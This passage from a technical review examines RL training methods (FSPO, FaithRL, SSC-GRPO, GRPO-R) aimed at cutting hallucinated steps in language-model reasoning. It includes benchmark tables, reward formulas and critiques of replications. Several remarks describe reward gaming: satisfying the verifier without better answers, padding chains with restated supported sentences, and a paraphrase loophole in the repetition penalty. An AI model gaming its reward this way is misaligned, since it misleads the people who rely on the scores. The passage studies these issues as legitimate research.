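| MATH-500 | 35.7 → 75.5 | 51.6 → 74.7 | 33.1 → 68.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 → 16.7 | 6.7 → 20.0 | 6.7 → 13.3 |

These are large gains, but they come from the whole training run. The mathematics problems had no sentence check, so most of the improvement in mathematics probably came from ordinary GRPO.

Some of the gain on HaluEval may also come from learning to answer in the right format. Two of the three models started well below the 50% that guessing would give. A model that guessed at random but gave a usable choice only 73% of the time would score about 36.7%, the same as the untrained Llama model. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report that an untrained 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier Llama 3 release scored 65.34%, close to the 67.1% that Li and Ng's Llama model reached after training.

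A separate experiment is more informative about the sentence check. Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base in three ways: GRPO with an outcome reward, GRPO with the combined reward but no sign flip, and full FSPO. They tracked accuracy on MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA during training. FSPO was ahead of both alternatives on both benchmarks, which suggests that the flip helps beyond the combined reward. Adding FSPO to a different training algorithm, Reinforce++, also gave better results than Reinforce++ alone.

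Accuracy on HaluEval rose as the number of factual training questions went from 1,000 to 2,000, but it was lower with 4,000 and 8,000, and performance on mathematics also fell at 8,000. Li and Ng take this as a sign that the method needs little data. The model may also have learned the format of the task quickly, or eventually learned to satisfy the verifier in ways that don't improve its answers. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

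All three hallucination benchmarks score only the final answer or choice. Only one figure in the paper covers the reasoning steps. It shows that FSPO's responses were about as long as GRPO's and had much higher factuality scores. The similar length is some evidence that FSPO did not raise its scores by padding. But the paper mentions no sentence scorer other than HHEM-2.1, the verifier used in training, so the same verifier probably produced these scores, as in Jiao and colleagues' experiment. An average score can also rise when supported sentences replace neutral ones, even if the number of false claims stays the same.

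### Two re-runs with mixed results

Two teams have since trained models with FSPO as a baseline for their own methods. Nie and colleagues used three small models and 16 rollouts per question. They also added the passages to the prompt, which changes the task from recalling facts to staying faithful to a source, so their experiment is not a direct replication.

The table shows averages over five question-answering datasets. "Faithful" is the percentage of answers that a judge model rated as supported by the passage. "Accuracy" measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

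| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | FSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Faithful | 66.20 | 77.29 | 69.50 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Accuracy | 44.87 | 38.71 | 54.17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Faithful | 81.32 | 80.00 | 81.69 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy | 60.21 | 63.73 | 61.54 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Faithful | 90.12 | 81.80 | 90.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy | 69.25 | 69.90 | 69.45 |

FSPO's answers were more faithful but less accurate than GRPO's for both Qwen3 models, and less faithful but more accurate for the distilled model. For Qwen3-1.7B, FSPO led by more than eight points in faithfulness because GRPO made the untrained model less faithful, while FSPO barely changed it. For Qwen3-0.6B, FSPO's gain over the untrained model was smaller than the variation between training runs. On this evidence, FSPO protected the Qwen3 models from a side effect of GRPO but did not make them noticeably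 more faithful.

That protection didn't extend to harder questions, which Nie and colleagues wrote to trigger errors the untrained models had made in their reasoning. FSPO's answers to these questions were less faithful than GRPO's for both models tested (44.45% against 52.94% for the distilled model, and 54.26% against 62.16% for Qwen3-1.7B), but still more faithful than the untrained models' answers. On general benchmarks, the distilled model did better with FSPO than with GRPO on TruthfulQA and both mathematics tests, but worse on HaluEval and a test of common sense.

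It's unclear whether this re-run used the full method. Nie and colleagues describe FSPO as averaging the sentence scores over the chain without penalizing individual unfaithful steps. That description matches the combined reward but omits the sign flip. If their code also omitted it, they tested the version that Li and Ng had found weaker.

The other re-run is closer to the original. Hu and colleagues, who developed the SSC-GRPO method, used a similar mixture of 2,000 HotpotQA questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems. Each cell below gives GRPO's score, then FSPO's. The last column averages seven benchmarks, including three that are not in the table.

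| Model | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HotpotQA | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 51.08 / 54.32 | 19.58 / 18.72 | 9.72 / 10.94 | 73.40 / 72.00 | 43.77 / 43.85 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.80 / 73.42 | 54.46 / 49.08 | 17.80 / 18.73 | 84.80 / 83.60 | 64.27 / 63.09 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 69.80 / 68.90 | 40.27 / 41.13 | 23.78 / 25.22 | 54.00 / 52.80 | 43.25 / 43.62 |

FSPO beat GRPO for all three models on HotpotQA, the benchmark most like FSPO's factual training data, and for two models on HaluEval. It did slightly worse on MATH-500 for all three, and more than five points worse on TruthfulQA for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The two methods' averages differ little. FSPO's is higher for two models, but the averages include two AIME contests of 30 problems each, and one more correct answer in either would raise the average by about half a point, which is more than FSPO's lead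 for either model.

Both teams had less reason to tune FSPO than their own methods, so these results may understate what it can do. Still, neither found a gain close to the 35 points on HaluEval that Li and Ng reported for their best model. Neither team published a count of false or unsupported sentences in FSPO's reasoning chains, so the only measurement of its effect on the reasoning is still Li and Ng's own.

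## FaithRL: restarting from the first unsupported sentence

Nie and colleagues counted unsupported sentences in the reasoning chains of models trained with their method, FaithRL. The method trains models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters to answer questions from a passage in the prompt, so it targets faithfulness to that passage rather than factual accuracy.

### The gap between answers and chains

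Before any training, Nie and colleagues tested two models on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. They used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to check each answer and each sentence of the reasoning against the article. They told it to skip remarks with no factual content, such as "Wait, I need to think".

| Model | Supported answers | Chains with no unsupported sentence | Key paths with no unsupported sentence |
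|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.4% | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.0% | 28.4% | 52.9% |

The key path is the chain of sentences that mattered most to the answer. To find it, the researchers removed sentences one at a time and measured how much less predictable the answer became. They started with the sentence whose removal had the largest effect, found the earlier sentence that mattered most to that one, and repeated this until they reached the article.

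This procedure probably misses some of what the answer depends on. For example, Mary Shelley's age when *Frankenstein* came out depends on two dates, but the path follows only one sentence at each stage. If a chain states a date twice, removing either one may have little effect, so the path could skip both.

Nie and colleagues conclude that hallucination is more common in the chains than in the answers. That is true per response, but a chain has many more sentences that can be unsupported. In the 1.5B model's chains, 21.0% of sentences were unsupported when the answer was right and 40.6% when it was wrong. Overall, then, between 59% and 79% of the sentences were supported, a range that includes the 67.4% for answers. Even at 79%, a 12-sentence chain with independent errors would be fully supported only 6% of the time.

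### Cutting the chain and writing a new ending

For each training question, the model first writes eight rollouts. HHEM-2.1, the verifier that Li and Ng used for FSPO, checks each reasoning chain sentence by sentence. FaithRL cuts the chain at the first sentence the verifier rejects, adds the sentences before the cut to the prompt, and has the model write a new ending. The original rollout stays in the group, so training can compare two endings to the same opening. If the verifier accepts the whole chain, the model writes a fresh rollout from the question. Either way, the group has 16 rollouts in the end.

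Suppose the passage gives Shelley's birth date and the publication date of *Frankenstein*, and the question is how old she was when the novel came out. The model correctly writes that the novel appeared in January 1818, but then gives her birth date as August 1792 and answers 25. FaithRL keeps the sentence about 1818 and resamples the rest. The new ending has the correct birth date, August 1797, and the correct answer, 20.

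A wrong answer earns −1 and a right one +1. If $R$ is the reward of the original rollout and $R'$ that of the new one, the shared prefix gets an average of

$$\frac{R + R'}{2} = \frac{-1 + 1}{2} = 0$$

The old ending gets a reward of −1 and the new one gets +1. The two rollouts differ only after the cut. Rollouts written separately would usually differ from the first sentence onward, so their rewards would give little information about where the error was.

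The prefix's average advantage is zero only if the whole group's average reward is also zero, because GRPO measures each reward against that average. If 12 of the 16 rollouts are right, the standard formula gives advantages of about +0.58 for right answers and −1.73 for wrong ones. The shared prefix then has an average advantage of −0.58, even though its sentence about 1818 is true.

The contrast also disappears if both endings are right, so resampling with an outcome reward can't correct the original Shelley chain.

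Research on mathematics suggests that it is sensible to cut a flawed reasoning chain early. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed chains by Qwen3-4B on the 2026 AIME, cut each at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. In the examples it plots, continuations from early cuts often reached the right answer, but the success rate dropped sharply at some later cut and stayed low. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) gives an example in which the model continued from the first 75% of a flawed solution, reasoned along similar lines and reached another wrong answer.

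FaithRL depends heavily on the verifier correctly locating the first unsupported sentence. After a false alarm, the model rewrites an ending that may have been fine, and the original and new endings differ mostly by chance. A missed error can do more damage, because it stays in the prefix and both endings may build on it. *CausalOPD* (2026), a later method, also keeps the verified opening and trains on what follows. It excludes chains with a wrong conclusion but no detected error, since the verifier must have missed something. FaithRL keeps such chains and penalizes every sentence in them.

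### A reward for each sentence

FaithRL also scores sentences directly, which lets it act on false claims behind right answers. A sentence gets $R_{\text{fact}} = 1$ if the verifier finds it supported and −1 otherwise. The reward for its tokens is

$$R_{\text{chain}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\ R_{\text{fact}} + R_{\text{inf}} + R_{\text{rep}} & \text{if the answer is right} \end{cases}$$

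where $R_{\text{inf}}$ and $R_{\text{rep}}$ are penalties for redundancy and repetition. The answer's own tokens always get +1 or −1 for correctness.

In the Shelley chain that correctly answers yes, the sentence with 1792 now gets −1, before any other penalties, and the answer gets +1.

Nie and colleagues apply the sentence scores only when the final answer is right because they want to discourage every path that leads to a wrong one. This also prevents a model from getting a good reward by quoting the passage accurately and then answering the question wrong. The drawback is that true sentences also get −1 when the chain ends in a wrong answer. Resampling reduces this problem if the same sentences also appear in a rollout that reaches the right answer.

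Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) made a different choice in a separate method, also called *FaithRL*. Their method filters the advantage. In its preferred setting, unsupported steps get no credit for a right answer and supported steps get no blame for a wrong one. The table shows which way each rule pushes the probability of the birth year in the four rollouts from the start of the report, ignoring the redundancy and repetition penalties.

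| Birth year in the chain | Answer | Outcome reward | Nie's sentence reward | Gui's filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1797 | Yes (right) | Up | Up | Up |
| 1792 | Yes (right) | Up | Down | No push |
| 1797 | No (wrong) | Down | Down | No push |
| 1802 | No (wrong) | Down | Down | Down |

Nie's rule is the only one of the three that penalizes 1792, but it also penalizes the true date in the third row.

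The sentence reward has no neutral verdict, although the judge in the NewsQA test had one. A harmless remark such as "Let me check that again" therefore gets −1 unless the verifier accepts it, which may teach the model to write fewer such remarks.

### True sentences that add nothing

If every supported sentence earns a point, a model can score well by restating the passage. This happened during training. One question asked whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier. The 1.5B model wrote over and over that Ringo Lam directed the first and Henri Colpi the second, and wrote more than a dozen times that something "aligns" with the information provided. It gave Lam's date of birth and Colpi's dates of birth and death in its chain, but never compared the two birth dates.

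The February 2026 version of the paper discourages this with limits on length. If $j$ is a sentence's position in the chain and $|S_j|$ its number of tokens, the penalty is

$$R_{\text{inf}} = -\lambda_s\,(j - L_s)_+ - \lambda_t\,(|S_j| - L_t)_+$$

where $L_s$ and $L_t$ are the limits, $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_t$ set the size of the penalties, and $(x)_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. Nie and colleagues call this an "information gain" reward, but it doesn't measure information. A late sentence that supplies the missing date gets the same penalty as an empty one of the same length in the same place.

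A revised version compares meanings instead. It finds the earlier sentence most similar to the new one and, if the similarity is above 0.90, counts how many sentences so far have matched that earlier sentence. Each match adds 0.2 to the penalty, so the first restatement of a supported sentence earns 0.8, the second 0.6 and the fifth nothing. There may be a loophole. If each paraphrase is closest to the previous paraphrase rather than to the original, the count stays at one and every restatement earns 0.8.

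The other penalty, $R_{\text{rep}}$, targets literal repetition. It compares the number of distinct short word sequences in a chain with the total number, and grows as more of them repeat.

In the February experiments, removing only the limit on sentence length lowered the 1.5B model's average accuracy from 56.8% to 32.7%. Removing only the limit on the number of sentences lowered it to 44.7%. Removing both limits made outputs so long that training collapsed.

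### Results on answers

Nie and colleagues trained each model on 8,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and tested it on five question-answering datasets. These are the February averages, in percent. "Faithful" and "accuracy" mean the same as in the FSPO comparison.

| Model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Faithful | 66.2 | 74.8 | 81.0 |
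| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Accuracy | 44.9 | 38.9 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Faithful | 81.3 | 79.4 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy | 60.2 | 38.6 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Faithful | 90.1 | 88.2 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy | 69.3 | 69.2 | 71.6 |

(For Qwen3-1.7B, the paper prints accuracy averages of 71.2 for GRPO and 73.6 for FaithRL, but its five separate scores average to the figures above.)

FaithRL leads in every comparison, though its lead in supported answers over the best alternative method ranges from 6.2 points for the distilled model to 0.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B.

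The revised version, which is the source of the FSPO comparison in the previous section, makes FaithRL's lead over GRPO look less secure. On the distilled model, FaithRL averaged 79.8% supported answers over five runs, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, compared with 77.3% for GRPO. That reduced the lead from 6.2 points to 2.5. GRPO's accuracy on Qwen3-0.6B changed even more, from 38.6% to 63.7%. FaithRL's February score would be less than half a point above that new figure, instead of 25 points ahead.

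The distilled model still had higher accuracy than GRPO after the revision (62.3% against 38.7%), but the gap may partly reflect how the two models phrase their answers. The accuracy score is based on word overlap, which penalizes extra words. If the reference answer is "1797", the correct answer "She was born in August 1797" scores about 29%. This could explain why GRPO made the model's answers better supported but lowered their accuracy scores. FaithRL's responses averaged 337 tokens during training, compared with 1,027 for GRPO.

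Resampling contributed less than the length penalties. In the February experiments, removing resampling lowered the distilled model's share of supported answers from 81.0% to 78.6%, and its accuracy by about half a point. Most of the loss came from TriviaQA, where the share of supported answers fell from 76.2% to 69.7%. That share barely changed on SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia passages.

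The fresh rollouts for clean chains also seem to matter. When the model wrote new endings for flawed chains but no extra rollouts for clean ones, support was 77.6%, lower than with no resampling. Nie and colleagues also tried filling the leftover places in the group with chains cut at a random sentence, which gave 77.3%. They didn't test random cuts in place of cuts at the first rejected sentence, so it's unclear how much the location of the cut matters.

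### What happened to the chains

On NewsQA questions answered correctly, the share of unsupported sentences in the distilled model's chains fell from 21.0% to 7.5% after training, according to the revised version (the February version has 6.1% instead of 7.5%). For Qwen3-1.7B, the share fell from 8.3% to 5.1% in the February version. Qwen3-32B judged these sentences, while HHEM-2.1 supplied the training reward. This makes the result more convincing than those of Jiao and colleagues or Li and Ng, who apparently used the same verifier for both. However, the comparison is only with the untrained model, and if the trained model answers more questions correctly, the figures before and after training cover different sets of questions.

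Nie and colleagues also tracked the distilled model on NewsQA while training it with ordinary GRPO. The share of supported answers rose, but the share of key paths in which every sentence was supported fell. They conclude that an outcome reward makes hallucination in the chain worse.

The curve fits that explanation, but it covers one small model on one dataset, and answers improved only slightly. In the February results, GRPO raised support on NewsQA from 67.4% to 68.5%, while accuracy fell from 34.1% to 30.5%. Like the clean-chain rate, the measure depends on length. If each sentence has a 79% chance of being supported, a four-sentence path is clean 39% of the time and a six-sentence path 24%. If GRPO made the paths longer, the curve could fall even if the error rate per sentence stayed the same.

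An independent experiment avoids that problem by averaging over steps. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 to reason from supplied text. They used GRPO with either an answer reward alone or an answer reward plus a verifier's score for the steps. Two judge models, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, then rated how well the text supported the steps. Each cell gives the Qwen judge's score, then the Gemma judge's.

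| Model | Before training | Answer reward | Answer and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.7 / 68.2 | 63.6 / 64.8 | 74.6 / 74.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3 / 74.3 | 77.7 / 75.6 | 78.7 / 76.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.3 / 78.4 | 76.1 / 77.5 | 79.1 / 79.8 |

The answer reward improved answers at all three model sizes, but support for the steps fell in the smallest model, rose slightly in the 4B model and fell slightly in the 8B model. Adding the step reward improved both answers and steps. The results in the last column warrant some caution because the verifier learned from labels from other language models, including the Qwen judge. That overlap doesn't affect the comparison between the first two columns.

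Other experiments showed no decline. When Gui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, the share of supported steps did not meaningfully improve, while their own method raised it from 51.4% to 82.5%. Their test was stricter because it required each step to draw on the evidence needed for the answer, and they used the same judge for training and measurement.

*Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports that GRPO with a reward mainly for right answers raised accuracy on a set of hard logic problems from 46.0% to 91.3%. The share of reasoning chains that a GPT model judged sound rose much less, from 9.0% to 22.0%.

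An outcome reward therefore sometimes makes reasoning chains less faithful to their source, most clearly so far in models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

### Questions built from unsupported sentences

If a model misreads a passage but still gets the answer right, the same misreading might cause a wrong answer to another question. To test this, Nie and colleagues collected NewsQA responses that reached the right answer despite at least one unsupported sentence in the chain. They gave GPT-5.2 the article, the original question and the chain with the faulty sentence marked, and had it write five new questions answerable from the article. The untrained model tried each question five times, and the researchers kept the question it got wrong most often.

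On the questions the researchers kept, the distilled model gave unsupported answers 59.5% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B did so 48.8% of the time. These rates are not typical of follow-up questions, because each question kept was the hardest of five candidates. Luck could also account for much of the high rates if they were calculated from the same attempts used to choose the questions. For example, if all five candidates were equally hard and the model had a 35% chance of failing each attempt, the candidate with the most failures would still show a failure rate of about 60% on average.

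The questions were also hard by design. GPT-5.2's instructions required at least one additional distraction, a wrong line of reasoning that looked simpler than the right one, and a correct answer that depended on at least two steps of telling similar facts apart. A small model might fail such questions whether or not it had misread the article before. Nie and colleagues don't report a good control for this, which would be to use the same instructions with a supported sentence marked instead and compare the failure rates.

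After training, FaithRL's answers to these questions were better supported than GRPO's (69.3% versus 52.9% for the distilled model, and 69.4% versus 62.2% for Qwen3-1.7B). But GRPO also raised the distilled model's score from 40.5%, even though the model's key paths on NewsQA had become less faithful. Part of that improvement may come from selection too, since the researchers chose questions that the untrained model failed on, and a changed model may fail on different ones. Still, the improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that a less faithful chain reliably leads to more mistakes on related questions.

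### Model size, tasks and judges

Nie and colleagues list model size, the range of tasks and dependence on automatic judges as limitations. The largest model they trained has 1.7 billion parameters, and larger ones may have less to gain. Before FaithRL training, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 gave supported answers to 87.2% of the NewsQA questions, compared with 67.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version.

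FaithRL's training and main tests all used questions with a supplied passage. The benefits may extend to other tasks, since the distilled model's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 85.8% on GSM8K and from 71.8% to 78.4% on MATH-500, although the training data contained no mathematics sets. But FaithRL currently needs a passage to check each sentence against, so it can't train a model to recall Shelley's birth year from memory.

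Whether FaithRL helps at all can depend on the verifier. When Nie and colleagues replaced HHEM-2.1 with Qwen3-8B as the verifier, training with FaithRL reduced Qwen3-1.7B's share of supported answers from 90.1% to 81.3%. For the distilled model, the same replacement lowered support by only 1.5 points and raised accuracy by almost four.

Pham and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B as a judge on 2,044 human-labeled reasoning steps. They chose the chains containing these steps because other judge models disagreed about them. Qwen3-8B's F1 score, which combines the share of errors a judge finds with the share of its flagged errors that are real, was 49.6. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 81.5.

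## SSC-GRPO and GRPO-R: signals taken from the model itself

FSPO and FaithRL check a model's steps against a passage, but most of what a model writes has no passage to check it against. SSC-GRPO and GRPO-R instead take their step-level signals from the model they are training. SSC-GRPO compares a step with the model's other attempts at the same question, and GRPO-R measures activity inside the model as it writes.

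### Errors that disappear in isolation

The case for using the model's own knowledge rests on a test by Hu and colleagues, who developed SSC-GRPO. They gave 2,500 mathematics problems to a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and used the much larger Qwen3-235B as a judge. The test had four steps:

1. The small model writes a chain and an answer.
2. The judge compares the answer with the standard solution and sets right answers aside.
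3. If the answer is wrong, the judge finds the first sentence that threw the solution off course. It decides whether that sentence contradicts something earlier (a context conflict) or is false in itself (a factual error).
4. The judge rewrites a factual error as a standalone question, which the small model answers without seeing the earlier text.

If the model answers the standalone question incorrectly, Hu and colleagues classify the error as a knowledge gap. If it answers correctly, they call the original error a context-sensitive factual hallucination, because the model knew the fact but got it wrong during its reasoning. They repeated the classification with a second judge from another company.

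| Result | Qwen3-235B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| Context-sensitive factual hallucination | 22.8% | 21.0% |
| Context conflict | 7.1% | 10.2% |
| Knowledge gap | 3.8% | 4.4% |

Context-sensitive errors made up 68% of the failures according to the first judge and 59% according to the second.

The "facts" in this test are mostly arithmetic, algebra and uses of theorems. In one of the paper's examples, a model listed the proper divisors of 220 correctly but added them up to 304 instead of 284. Context may not have caused that error. A model that gets a sum wrong 5% of the time at random will usually get it right on a second try, wherever the question appears. A good control would be to have the model rewrite the faulty step several times from the same point in the chain. If it kept making the mistake there but not in isolation, the context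 would be the likely cause.

Hu and colleagues have separate evidence that surrounding text can interfere. When they added irrelevant conditions to problems, the model's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 75.1% on GSM8K and from 78.0% to 71.2% on MATH-500. But these conditions were deliberately misleading, which the earlier steps of a chain usually aren't.

The test also set aside every right answer, so the 22.8% says nothing about how often false claims lie behind right answers.

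### Snowballing

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, had described a similar effect in earlier models. GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime and justified this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685, and 9677 is prime.) When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 was a factor of 9677, GPT-4 said no. They used the term snowballing for cases where a model commits to an early mistake and then makes further false claims to stay consistent with it.

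ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. When asked separately about their own false claims, ChatGPT recognized 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognized 87%. These rates may overstate the models' ability to spot their errors, because rejecting a false claim always requires answering "no" at some point in the follow-up. A model inclined to say "no" would do well even if it knew nothing about the number or senator.

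Both models usually gave their yes or no in the very first token, before any reasoning. They got far fewer answers wrong when asked to think step by step, but about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still came with a snowballed claim. In one chain, ChatGPT wrote that a city had three outgoing flights when it had two, then chose the flight that didn't exist. Later reasoning models can also be hard to correct. Lu and colleagues, in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, intervened where a hallucination began and found that chains often continued the flawed reasoning anyway.

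Snowballing requires an earlier mistake, whereas the errors that Hu and colleagues describe can follow from text that is entirely correct. In training, correcting the first false sentence might prevent later errors that build on it, but it doesn't reveal what caused the first one.

### When thinking loses a right answer

Similar failures occur with facts about the world. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked frontier models questions that required telling scientists apart, and also tested the models on each of the two relevant facts separately. Many wrong answers came from models that had both facts right. Putting the scientists' profiles in the prompt removed nearly all the errors.

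In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared the same model with its thinking mode on and off. On TriviaQA, thinking corrected 11.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers and turned another 7.5% from right to wrong. For example, the model correctly answered without thinking that Australia administers Christmas Island, but with thinking it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Some changes in both directions would occur by chance, since the model samples its answers at random. Comparing two runs without thinking would show how many.

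Wang and colleagues turned this comparison into a training method called MARGO, in which each GRPO group contains six rollouts with thinking and two without. If all six thinking rollouts are wrong, a group of only those six would provide no signal. If both direct answers are right, the mixed group gives each thinking rollout an advantage of about −0.58 and each direct answer about +1.73.

Across six factual benchmarks, MARGO raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy with thinking from 27.6% to 29.6%, compared with 27.9% for GRPO on the same questions. The gain depended on choosing training questions where the two modes differed clearly. In a test on Qwen3-4B, training on randomly chosen questions produced almost no gain. MARGO scores only the answers, not the reasoning chains.

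### SSC-GRPO: agreement between rollouts

SSC-GRPO tries to find the specific faulty step in a model's reasoning. If a model has learned a fact but sometimes misstates it, its other attempts will often contain the correct version. GRPO already samples several rollouts per question, eight in this case, so SSC-GRPO can compare them.

The method takes each step of a rollout and asks the model whether another rollout supports it, contradicts it or does neither. These verdicts count as +1, −1 and 0. If $c_{i,k,j}$ is the verdict of rollout $j$ on step $k$ of rollout $i$, the step's score is

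$$r_{i,k} = \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_j\, c_{i,k,j}, \qquad \alpha_j = \begin{cases} 0.8 & \text{if rollout } j \text{ has the right answer} \\ 0.2 & \text{if it has a wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

The method therefore needs no reference document, but it does need the right answers.

Suppose three correct rollouts agree with a step, two incorrect ones contradict it and the other two are neutral. The score is $3 \times 0.8 - 2 \times 0.2 = 2.0$. Now suppose six incorrect rollouts agree with a false step and the only correct rollout contradicts it. The score is $6 \times 0.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, so the shared error still gets a positive score.

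The score then changes the size of the rollout's advantage $A_i$. Every token in the step gets $A_i\,w_{i,k}$, where

$$w_{i,k} = \mathrm{clip}\left(1 + \mathrm{sgn}(A_i)\,\lambda\,\frac{r_{i,k} - \mathrm{mean}(r_i)}{\mathrm{std}(r_i)},\ 1-\varepsilon_c,\ 1+\varepsilon_c\right)$$

The mean and standard deviation are over the steps of that rollout, and $\mathrm{sgn}(A_i)$ is the sign of the advantage, +1 or −1. Hu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.05 and $\varepsilon_c$ to 0.2, which keeps the weight between 0.8 and 1.2.

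Because of the standardization, a score of +0.4 helps a step only if it is above the average for its chain. Suppose a four-step chain has a wrong answer and its false step scores +0.4. If all the other rollouts agree with the other three steps, those steps score 2.0 each, and the false step gets about 9% more blame than under ordinary GRPO. If the other rollouts are neutral on those three steps, the steps score 0, and the false step gets about 9% less blame. A shared error therefore benefits most when the other steps in its chain are unusual.

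The weight cannot change the sign of the advantage. In the four-rollout Shelley example, the other three chains contradict 1792, so the false date scores −1.2. If the chain's other two sentences score +1.2 and 0, the weight on the date is about 0.94, and the false date still gets an advantage of +0.94. FSPO would have made that advantage negative. The weight also has no effect when every rollout answers yes.

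With $\lambda$ at 0.05, a step must also be four standard deviations from the chain's average to reach the limits of 0.8 and 1.2, which is impossible in a chain with fewer than 17 steps. Most adjustments are therefore only a few percent. Hu and colleagues found that larger adjustments did harm. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.2 lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.4% to 82.8%, and removing both the scaling and the clipping made training collapse.

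Scoring steps by agreement also penalizes originality. A correct step scores 0 if no other rollout contains it, while a sentence that restates the problem may score highly because every rollout supports it.

### What SSC-GRPO improved

Hu and colleagues trained three models on the same mixture of mathematics and HotpotQA questions as in their FSPO re-run. The table gives the average over all seven benchmarks, then over the three on hallucination (HaluEval, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA).

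| Model | GRPO | FSPO | SSC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.8 / 26.8 | 43.9 / 28.0 | 47.3 / 28.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 64.3 / 47.4 | 63.1 / 47.1 | 66.0 / 48.6 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 43.3 / 44.6 | 43.6 / 45.1 | 45.5 / 46.2 |

SSC-GRPO's overall average was 1.7 to 3.5 points above GRPO's and 1.9 to 3.4 points above FSPO's. The paper's advertised gains of 1.0 to 1.8 points are over SEED-GRPO, a different method that adjusts whole rollouts according to the model's uncertainty. The largest gain, 3.5 points over GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, is less impressive than it looks because most of it comes from solving five more problems on the 2025 AIME, where a problem counted as solved if any of 32 attempts was right.

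The gains on the hallucination benchmarks are smaller but more consistent. SSC-GRPO beat GRPO in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.6 points. FSPO, which used outside evidence in training, still scored higher than SSC-GRPO on HaluEval for both Qwen models.

Hu and colleagues also repeated their four-step test on Qwen3-4B-Instruct after training. Compared with the untrained model, context-sensitive errors fell from 22.8% to 16.9% of all cases, and right answers rose from 66.3% to 72.2%. Ordinary GRPO also makes the model better at mathematics and would probably have reduced these errors too, so the fall doesn't measure the agreement score's own effect. Context-sensitive errors still made up 61% of the remaining failures.

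The method also depends on the model's ability to compare its own rollouts. Hu and colleagues checked this ability against GPT-4.1's verdicts on pairs from the training questions.

| Model | Pairs | Same verdict as GPT-4.1 | "Supports" verdicts confirmed | "Contradicts" verdicts confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 210 | 74.8% | 95.4% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 553 | 84.6% | 97.4% | 76.3% |

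Hu and colleagues describe the precision as high for both kinds of verdict, but between a quarter and a third of the contradiction verdicts were wrong. Most other mistakes were pairs wrongly labeled neutral. They consider these mistakes harmless because a neutral verdict adds nothing to the score. Standardizing the scores undermines that argument, because a step that scores 0 falls below the average in any chain whose other steps mostly agree with the other rollouts.

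The comparisons made each training step take 43% longer for the Instruct model and 46% longer for the Base model, which the paper rounds to about 40%.

Agreement is most useful when errors vary from one attempt to the next. In the mathematics test, only 3.8% of cases failed because of knowledge gaps, so the model's attempts could usually agree on something correct. Agreement is less useful for factual recall, where a model can repeat the same error. Wang and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model of the same size got 48% of TriviaQA questions wrong both with and without thinking. If a model consistently recalls 1792 as Mary Shelley's birth year, its eight rollouts will all support the false date.

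### GRPO-R: the depth of a step

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and researchers can decode the activity at any layer into a provisional prediction of the next token. In *Mechanistic Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure how much these predictions differ among the later layers. They interpret large differences as deep reasoning, because the model is still revising its prediction, and small ones as shallow pattern-matching. They use these differences to give each step of a reasoning chain a reasoning score.

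Sun and colleagues built a dataset to find out how the score behaves when a model hallucinates. It contains 2,144 chains, written by two models distilled from R1, on 329 questions in mathematics, science and multi-hop question answering, which requires combining several facts. A hallucinated chain had to be persuasive and contain a step after which more than 90% of continuations gave a wrong answer. To select persuasive chains, they filtered out obviously illogical reasoning and gave human annotators three to eight minutes to find an error in borderline chains. If the annotators missed the error, the chain was kept as a hallucination.

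Three patterns were more common in the hallucinated chains:

- Depth varied more between steps early in the chain.
- Later steps paid more attention to earlier ones that were unusually shallow or excessively deep.
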